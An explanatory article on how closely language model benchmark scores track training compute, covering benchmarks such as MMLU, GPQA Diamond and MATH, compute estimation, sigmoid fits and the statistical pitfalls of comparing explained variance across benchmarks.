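# How closely language model benchmark scores follow training compute, and why some scatter more than others

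## The benchmarks, training compute and the curve fitted between them

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. One of the best predictors of that score is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. When researchers plot many models' scores against the logarithm of their training compute, the points rise from left to right. On some benchmarks they lie close to a single curve, and on others they scatter widely. A common explanation is that recall of facts depends on scale, while multi-step reasoning depends more on the developer's training data and method.

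Ten benchmarks supply most of the evidence. They run roughly from recall to multi-step reasoning, and several of them mix the two.

### What the benchmarks contain

TriviaQA is the most direct test of recall. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) presents 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, along with documents containing the answers. Language model evaluations now usually leave out the documents, so the model has to answer from what it retained in training. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) describes TriviaQA's questions as largely factual and gives the example "Who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?" The model writes its own answer, so the floor, the score expected from guessing, is close to zero.

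The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), created by Clark and colleagues, is a set of school science questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13. It is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Clark and colleagues ran two simple programs on every question. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence stating the answer, and the other measured how often words from the question and words from each option occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is in ARC-Easy because many web pages state that barometers measure pressure. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is in ARC-Challenge. The answer is luster, but "mineral" is strongly associated with "hardness", one of the wrong options. ARC-Easy therefore leans towards recall, while ARC-Challenge mixes recall with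 a step or two of inference.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students gather the questions by hand from practice exams and other free sources. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign, drives up to a house and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. The model must choose the correct statement about whether he can recover damages. A much easier mathematics question requires counting the whole numbers from 25 to 100. MMLU mostly tests recall, though the extent varies by subject. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects emphasise mathematics or calculation.

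Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than half of eight small models answered correctly, added science and engineering problems, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 19 points higher on the new test when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas doing so tends to lower scores on the original MMLU.

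HellaSwag fits neither end of the range well. Its items call for everyday knowledge of how events unfold, but little specialist knowledge and no calculation. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took short passages from video captions and how-to articles and offered four possible continuations of each, with the wrong ones written by a language model. In one item, a woman chases a dog outside, trying to bathe it, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The researchers trained a classifier to detect machine-written endings, replaced the ones it caught, and repeated the cycle until its accuracy stopped falling. People still choose correctly 95.6% of the time.

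GPQA Diamond requires both specialist knowledge and long deductions. It covers graduate-level science, including organic chemistry, quantum mechanics, astrophysics and genetics (*Infant Agent*, 2024). According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts wrote the parent set of 448 questions to resist web search, and skilled non-experts with more than half an hour of web access averaged 34% on it. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

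BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 tasks. Its compilers started from a collection of 204, keeping tasks on which no model of the time beat the average human rater, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A model may have to work out whether a logical formula is true, spot the sarcastic sentence in a pair, name the shape that a line of code draws, or keep track of objects that several people swap. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) divides the tasks into traditional language tasks and algorithmic ones, so the benchmark mainly, but not only, tests reasoning. It also contains shortcuts, such as in the shapes task, where three line-drawing commands always mean a triangle, as Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

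The last two benchmarks consist of free-response mathematics problems. For GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired people to write school-level word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one printed example, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each, and one drinks five, for a total of 22, which leaves 14. The printed answer is 11 because its addition includes an extra 3, so a model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, but errors of this kind are why the ceiling, the highest attainable score, often lies below 100%.

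MATH is a set of competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5 by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). One problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions to x² + 2x = i. The answer is (1 − √2)/2. Level 5 contains the hardest problems in each subject, including those from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On a sample of 20 problems from all levels, a university student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

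| Benchmark | Main demand | Questions | Answer format | Floor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall | 95,000 | Free text | About 0% | Joshi and colleagues |
| ARC-Easy | Mostly recall | 5,197 (2,376 for testing) | Usually four options | 25% | Clark and colleagues |
| MMLU | Mostly recall, mixed | 15,908 (14,079 for testing) | Four options | 25% | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 |
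| HellaSwag | Everyday plausibility | 70,000 (10,000 for testing) | Four options | 25% | Zellers and colleagues |
| ARC-Challenge | Mixed | 2,590 (1,172 for testing) | Usually four options | 25% | Clark and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | Mixed | 12,032 | Up to ten options, 9.47 on average | About 11% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | Mixed, expert level | 198 | Four options | 25% | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
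| BIG-Bench Hard | Mostly reasoning, mixed | 6,511 in 23 tasks | Varies by task | About 30% as multiple choice | Kearns |
| GSM8K | Multi-step reasoning | 8,500 (1,000 for testing) | Free number | About 0% | Cobbe and colleagues |
| MATH Level 5 | Multi-step reasoning | Hardest level of a set of 12,500 | Free, exact match | About 0% | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 |

The 30% floor for BIG-Bench Hard is the average guessing rate across the 19 tasks that Kearns analysed in multiple-choice form. Eight of the benchmark's tasks have only two options, so guessing earns 50% on those, while others have as many as 19 options. Models can also score below a floor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and their training, found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs. The model often failed to follow the required answer format, and the scoring program gives no credit for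 answers that don't.

### Which of them leading models have saturated

By late 2026, leading models score near the maximum on most of these tests. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. In its *GPQA Diamond* ranking, last updated on 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45%, equivalent to 189 of the 198 questions, and the third-placed model is less than a percentage point behind. Kazemi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the best models exceeded 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers had stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI describes MATH Level 5 as reaching saturation and has added harder mathematics tests.

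Scores on MMLU levelled off earlier. Wang and colleagues found that the leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%, little changed from GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023, and attributed this partly to unanswerable or wrongly marked questions. They also noted that GPT-4's scores were close to perfect on several other established benchmarks. HellaSwag, ARC and GSM8K, which belong to that older generation, no longer separate leading models. MMLU-Pro has very probably saturated too. GPT-4o had the top score on it in 2024, at 72.6%, but scored only 49% on GPQA Diamond, which has since saturated. It is less clear whether TriviaQA has.

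A saturated benchmark is still useful for studying scale, since the scores of older and smaller models spread out between floor and ceiling. But saturation means the newest models add little to the curve. Most of the useful points come from models released between 2020 and 2025.

### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish a count of the operations they used. They more often disclose the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, D, which are the words and word fragments it processed in training. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use the standard approximation:

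C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI checked this against the hardware. Meta reported 1.72 million hours on chips with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second, which at 40% of peak speed gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth, which is barely visible on a logarithmic axis. Llama 3.1 405B, a later model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Meta also states. That is 45 times the compute of Llama 2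 70B, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude more.

The 6ND formula needs adjusting for some models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters should be counted. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute elevenfold. For a model trained on the outputs of a larger one, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the formula leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

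For many commercial models, N and D are secret, so their training compute has to be estimated. Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Its figure for Mistral Large rests on a press report of what the company spent on training. Errors of this size move a model's point sideways on the plot and can make its score look too high or too low for its compute. The estimates also usually omit post-training, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which can change the score a great deal.

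### The S-shaped curve

A straight line fits benchmark scores poorly over a wide range of compute because scores have a floor and a ceiling. In Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 tests on MMLU, versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored within about a point of 25%, and the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. A line through the first three would have predicted no improvement. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the shallow trend at the time on another benchmark, MATH, and concluded that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. By 2024, Epoch AI had measured 43% on Level 5 alone with Qwen2-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters. Better data and training methods explain much of the error, but a trend measured near the floor would have been unreliable even without them.

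Researchers therefore often fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

S = f + (c − f) / (1 + exp(−b(log₁₀ C − m)))

Here S is the predicted score, C the training compute, f the floor and c the ceiling. The midpoint m is the value of log₁₀ C at which the score is halfway between f and c. The steepness is b. At the midpoint, the score rises at a rate of b(c − f)/4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and more slowly on either side.

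Kearns takes almost the same curve from item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with exams. There, the curve gives the chance that a person of a certain ability answers a question correctly. His version uses model size instead of compute and fixes the ceiling at 100%. Applying it to a whole benchmark assumes that all the questions are equally hard; if they aren't, the average score climbs more gradually. Epoch AI corrects for floors and ceilings by rescaling scores before fitting, so that guessing counts as 0 and the best attainable score as 1. The correction can be large when a benchmark contains faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors in about 40% of its questions.

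A worked example makes the formula concrete. Suppose that GPQA Diamond has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 96%, just above the best score on record at Vals AI, and take b = 1.2 and m = 26. These are round numbers that run near Epoch AI's measurements, not the result of a formal fit. For Llama 3.1 405B:

- log₁₀(3.8 × 10²⁵) = 25.58, which is 0.42 below the midpoint
- exp(1.2 × 0.42) = 1.66
- (96 − 25) / (1 + 1.66) = 26.7
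- S = 25 + 26.7 = 51.7%

Epoch AI measured 51%, so the residual (the actual score minus the predicted score) is −0.7 points. Other models lie much further from the same curve. DeepSeek-V2, trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, has a predicted score of 31% but scored 42%, a residual of +11 points. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a predicted score of 47% but scored 33%, a residual of −14 points, even though its estimated training compute is about 20 times that of DeepSeek-V2.

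### Pooled and within-family fits

A pooled fit draws a single curve through models from different developers, such as Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Its residuals reflect everything that differs between developers apart from compute, including training text, network design, post-training and year. A within-family fit removes most of those differences by using only models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same data and method, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. However, a family typically has only three to five members, so the curve is fitted to few points, and the result holds only for that developer's way of training.

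Ruan and colleagues treat model families as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. They combined scores on a range of standard benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Within each family, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). Across families, the same amount of compute produced quite different levels of capability. Their main analysis left out instruction-tuned models, whereas Epoch AI tests only chat versions, so differences in post-training add to the scatter in Epoch AI's plots but not in Ruan and colleagues' main results.

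Comparing the pooled fit with the fits within each model family is a way to test the common explanation. If mathematics scores scatter widely around the pooled curve but fall close to the curve for each family, the cause is something developers do differently. If they also scatter within families, the cause is more likely to be the benchmark or how evaluators score it.

### What to compare

Benchmarks can differ in how large the residuals are, how steeply the curve rises, and the range of compute it covers. These properties are separate, so a curve can fit closely or poorly whether it is steep or shallow. Residuals in percentage points indicate how far off a prediction from compute is likely to be, and explained variance expresses the same scatter relative to the total spread of scores. The slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

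The span is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute over which a score covers the middle 80% of the distance from floor to ceiling. On the illustrative GPQA Diamond curve, this means rising from about 32% to 89%. Few studies include models from across that whole range, and the part they sample affects both the slope and the apparent fit. Epoch AI found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP scored little or no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, but that scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above that level. A study limited to the models below 10²⁴ FLOP would have found almost no relationship between score and compute.

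## What explained variance measures and what distorts it

The formula for explained variance is:

R² = 1 − (residual variance / total variance)

The residual variance is the average squared residual, and the total variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. R² is 1 if every model lies exactly on the curve and 0 if the curve predicts scores no better than their mean does.

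R² depends on how large the residuals are relative to the spread of the scores, so the same scatter can produce very different values. Suppose the residuals on two benchmarks are typically 5 points. If the scores on one benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, its R² is 1 − 5²/20² = 0.94. If the scores on the other have a standard deviation of 7 points, its R² is 1 − 5²/7² = 0.49. The first plot would look much tighter, even though a prediction from compute would be about 5 points off on both benchmarks.

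### Typical error and rank correlation

The typical error is the square root of the residual variance, in percentage points. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' order by compute matches their order by score, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It needs no fitted curve, so a bend in the relationship doesn't lower it.

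Five of Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results show how the measures differ.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Rank by compute | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.1 × 10²³ | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 5 | 5 |

A straight line fitted to this data has an R² of 0.58 and a typical error of 5.5 points, and the rank correlation is 0.70. Without DeepSeek-V2, R² rises to 0.95 and the rank correlation to 1.

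R² is unstable in small samples. Three points of pure noise give a straight-line R² above 0.9 about one time in five, which matters for model families with only three members. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark scores to predict the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. FrontierMath scores gave an R² of 0.97 and GPQA Diamond scores 0.75, but the FrontierMath figure rested on about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so few. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models to compare benchmarks. Even with 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero.

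### How much compute the models cover

A pool of models that covers more compute usually has a higher R², even if the scatter stays the same. Suppose that scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that the typical error is 5 points, and that the models are spread evenly along the logarithmic axis. The expected R² is then:

| Range of compute in the pool | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 0.32 |
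| 2 orders of magnitude | 0.66 |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 0.81 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 0.88 |

The benchmark is the same in every row, but R² is higher for a wider pool because there is more variation for compute to explain. A steeper slope also raises R². At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, R² over one order of magnitude would be 0.49 instead of 0.32.

Explained variance also depends on which developers' models are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models, most of them from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 45% across the 122 from ten major developers. Mertens and colleagues attribute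 the difference to the smaller developers, whose models vary for many reasons unrelated to compute.

Each percentage is the part of a regression's R² credited to compute. The regression also includes the developer and the release period, which are both correlated with compute. To divide the credit, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages the rise in R² when compute enters. Compute therefore shares credit for any variation that the other factors could also explain, so its percentage is usually lower than the R² of a curve fitted to compute alone.

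The pool also contains many modified versions of the same models. Mertens and colleagues found training data sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard, and generally assigned each modified version the data size of its base model. Versions of one base model therefore have almost the same estimated compute, so compute can't explain why their scores differ. This lowers the share of the variation that compute explains. The 809 models also provide much less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would.

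Changing the pool of models can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) used the same leaderboard to compare MATH with MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over long stories. Across all 4,576 models, their rank correlation was about +0.5. In a subset of 188 that over-represents well-known models, it was −0.64. At least 161 of those 188 models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the subset covers a narrow range of sizes. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to this difference in size. But the correlation within the subset stays at about −0.63 after they control for parameter count, so the selection of models or differences in training probably contribute too. Other pairs are more stable, such as BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, whose correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subsets they tested.

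### Models at the floor or ceiling

On the illustrative GPQA Diamond curve, raising training compute from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, near the floor, adds only 4 points, while raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ adds 19. A pool of models near the floor would have an R² close to zero even if every model scored within a few points of the curve, because most of the variation in their scores would be noise.

Adding models that score at a benchmark's floor or ceiling to a wider pool can lower or raise R², depending on the curve being fitted. A straight line leaves large residuals, whereas a sigmoid passes close to the models at both ends. If most of the pool is at the floor or ceiling, the sigmoid can have a very high R² even though there are few models in between to check its predictions against.

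*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the floor's effect. It compares models of about one billion parameters trained on different text. For each benchmark, it divides the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score fluctuated near the end of training. This ratio was 27.9 for TriviaQA but only 1.2 for GSM8K, on which models this small solve hardly any problems. The low ratio is therefore weak evidence about how larger models' scores would scatter on GSM8K.

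A similar problem occurs at the ceiling. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts the prices of AI services for quality, estimates how informative five benchmarks are about models of different ability. Each is most informative below the 90th percentile of the models tested on it and least informative about the models at the top. On one benchmark, where the models were all of similar ability, the rank correlation between raw accuracy and estimated capability was only 0.21.

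Converting scores to log-odds, ln(S / (1 − S)), straightens the sigmoid so that researchers can fit a line to it. Mertens and colleagues did this after rescaling scores so that guessing counts as 0. The conversion also magnifies small differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so noise in scores near the floor can produce large residuals. An R² on this scale is therefore not directly comparable with one for scores in percentage points.

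### Noise in the scores

Even a model that lay exactly on the curve would usually score slightly above or below it, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats those questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set. If a model would answer a share p of that larger set correctly, the standard error of its score on n independent questions is:

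SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The error is largest at 50% accuracy, where it depends only on the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions in the released test set | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 points |

Sampling error alone can therefore make GPQA Diamond look less closely related to compute than MMLU. If scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 7 points, a sampling error of 3.6 points would limit R² to about 0.74 on GPQA Diamond, while an error of 0.4 points on MMLU would leave the limit above 0.99.

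However, the formula probably overstates the effect on R², because all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers all their scores and shifts the whole curve without adding much scatter. Some of the remaining noise comes from randomness in how a model writes its answers, and evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging repeated runs. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 3.3 points for GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. If this is the variation between runs, averaging 16 independent runs reduces the error to about 0.8 points.

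In other cases the formula understates the error because it assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for these clusters can more than triple the standard error.

Training also adds noise to benchmark scores. When Heineman and colleagues tested the last 30 saved copies of a one-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, the scores varied by 1.7 points, although the model had nearly finished training. They also used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks. The predictions tended to be worse on benchmarks where the larger model's score fluctuated more between saved copies, and this fluctuation accounted for 43% of the variation in prediction error.

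More questions don't always make a benchmark better at separating models. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen for their high ratio of spread to noise, did so more reliably than the full test. An earlier check of MMLU had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

### Errors in the compute estimates

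An error in estimated compute produces larger residuals, and so more scatter, on benchmarks whose scores rise more steeply with compute. Epoch AI's approximate slopes are 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for GPQA Diamond and 17 points for MATH Level 5. An error of a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, therefore changes the predicted score by 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 points on MATH Level 5.

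The top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-4's training compute is 5.4 times the bottom. Across that interval, the predicted score changes by about 9 points at the shallower slope and 12 at the steeper one. GPT-4's residual on the illustrative GPQA Diamond curve is −14 points at the central compute estimate, but it would be only about −7 if the true figure were at the bottom of the interval. An error in the compute estimate could therefore explain about half of GPT-4's residual, but probably not all of it.

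Training compute estimates vary widely in quality. For Llama 3 70B, which Meta documented fairly well, Epoch AI calculates 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from parameters and tokens and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from chip hours, and it uses a figure in between. The estimate for Zhipu AI's GLM-4 relies on a guess at the number of parameters and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. An error that large would move the predicted GPQA Diamond score by 12 points, and GLM-4 scored only 11 points above the guessing rate.

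Random errors in compute estimates also make the fitted slope too shallow, because they spread the points horizontally. If the models are evenly spread over two orders of magnitude and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, a true slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute would appear as about 9.4, and R² would fall by about a fifth. If the models covered only one order of magnitude, the same errors would reduce the fitted slope to less than half its true value.

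Leaving out models with uncertain compute avoids these errors but changes the sample. Epoch AI excludes many of the top-performing models, such as OpenAI's o1, from its trends because it has no compute estimates for them. Mertens and colleagues included 16 models, many of them large commercial ones, using third-party estimates of their size and training data. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis without these models.

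### Correlations between benchmarks

If compute strongly affects scores on two benchmarks, those scores should also correlate with each other. Epoch AI measured the correlations between 15 benchmarks, using at least five models evaluated on both benchmarks in each pair. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's fuller write-up reverses these figures, but its overview and the newsletter both give 0.79 for the same category, so the reversal is almost certainly a slip.) Models that score well in mathematics also tend to score well in coding and reasoning, and correlations are only modestly stronger within a category.

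Epoch AI warns that wide date ranges inflate these correlations. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are similar enough that benchmarks can rank them differently. A wide date range has the same effect in a plot against compute, because newer models are usually trained with more compute as well as better data and methods.

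A high correlation between two benchmarks therefore doesn't show that compute is the cause. It is safer to infer a high correlation from a close fit to compute. If a straight line on log compute explained 90% of the variation on both benchmarks for the same models, and scores rose with compute on both, the ordinary correlation between them would have to be at least 0.8. Epoch AI's medians are rank correlations, so this threshold doesn't apply to them exactly, but a correlation well below 0.8 suggests that at least one of the benchmarks depends substantially on something other than compute.

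### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of R² between benchmarks uses the same models, so that differences in developers, release dates and compute estimates affect every benchmark alike. Existing data rarely allow this. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of a complete table. Two benchmarks in such a collection can have scores from quite different sets of models, so researchers have to restrict the comparison to models with scores on both.

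Comparing explained variance across benchmarks requires models that cover the same range of compute, with enough of them scoring between the floor and ceiling of each benchmark. Testing the same models on every benchmark keeps the compute range the same, but models whose scores spread widely on TriviaQA may still be at the floor on GSM8K.

Models also have to be tested consistently. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself, using the same method throughout, but the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard scores came from outside sources that often tested models differently. Some of the scatter on those two benchmarks may therefore come from differences in testing. Mertens and colleagues had a similar problem with MATH Level 5, where one source gave models four worked examples and another gave none.

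When studies don't meet these conditions, the typical error in percentage points is better than R² for comparing them, because it doesn't automatically rise or fall with the range of compute. It can still mislead when many models score near the floor or ceiling, where even a poor prediction has a small error.

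## How closely each benchmark follows compute across developers

The most direct comparison covers GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, because one organisation, Epoch AI, ran both on chat models from many developers. Evidence on the older benchmarks comes from collections of leaderboard scores.

### GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

Six of the models tested on GPQA Diamond have compute estimates below 10²⁴ FLOP, and they scored between 6% and 32%. Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored lowest. Scores on MATH Level 5 rise by 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 12 points on GPQA Diamond above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI describes the MATH trend as much noisier.

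Ten models with compute estimates took both tests. Straight lines fitted to their scores give these results:

| Measure | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Typical error | 4.8 points | 9.6 points |
| Rank correlation with compute | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Slope per tenfold increase in compute | 7 points | 11 points |

Epoch AI's steeper slopes come from a larger set, which includes later models such as DeepSeek-R1.

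The typical error on MATH Level 5 is twice as large as on GPQA Diamond. Part of the difference is that MATH scores can range over 100 points, while GPQA Diamond has only 75 points above the guessing rate. As a share of the available range, the error is 10% on MATH and 6% on GPQA Diamond. Sampling error can't explain the rest, because GPQA Diamond has far fewer questions and should have more of it. However, compute predicts the ranking of the ten models about equally well on both benchmarks, and with so few models the gap in R² is weak evidence that one follows compute more closely than the other.

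Some models score much higher in mathematics than expected for their compute, without a similar advantage in science. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scores 19 points above the MATH line but only 2 or 3 points above the GPQA Diamond line. GPT-4 scores 12 points below the MATH line and 9 points below the GPQA Diamond line.

A model can outscore another developer's model that was trained with far more compute. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-V2 beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 9 points with about a twentieth of the compute. The gap is wider on MATH Level 5, where DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 46% with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same version of GPT-4 scored 21%.

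Even models with almost identical compute can be far apart. Three models of about 70 billion parameters each used 7.8 or 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Model | MATH Level 5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | Not listed |

At Epoch AI's slope of 17 points, the 36-point gap between Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MATH corresponds to about a hundredfold difference in compute. The two Llama models came from the same developer three months apart. The later one scored 17 points higher on MATH and 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond, although Epoch AI used somewhat different sampling settings for the two models.

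Updates to commercial models follow a similar pattern. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 23% to 58% on MATH and from 41% to 49% on GPQA Diamond between its May and September 2024 versions. Google hasn't disclosed the training compute for either version, so these results can't go on the plot.

The same is true of most of the highest scorers in Epoch AI's data from 2024. The best GPQA Diamond score with a compute estimate is 51%, from Llama 3.1 405B. Several models without one did better:

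| Model without a compute estimate | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 70% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 61% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 58% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 58% | 53% |

Both trends therefore mainly describe models whose developers publish parameter and token counts. Including models without published counts could well make the MATH trend noisier. OpenAI presented o1-mini as smaller than o1-preview, yet o1-mini scored 13 points higher on MATH and 9 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

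Differences in release date add scatter to both plots. Epoch AI notes that newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4, outperform older ones trained with the same compute. It attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and model designs.

### MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis to the scores on eight benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

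The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming. The first three together accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first component is the measure of general capability that follows compute closely within each family (R² above 0.9). The second and third components follow compute less closely.

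A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others, but a difference between model families can still affect some benchmarks much more than others. BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, used about as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B. Microsoft's Phi-2, trained partly on synthetic text, used about as much as Pythia-12B, from the research group EleutherAI.

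| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 31% | 50% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 69% | 57% | 81% |
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 26% | 41% | 70% |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 58% | 61% | 75% |

The gaps are about 5 points on HellaSwag but 39 and 32 points on MMLU. MMLU mostly tests recall, so these pairs are some evidence against the idea that recall depends mainly on scale.

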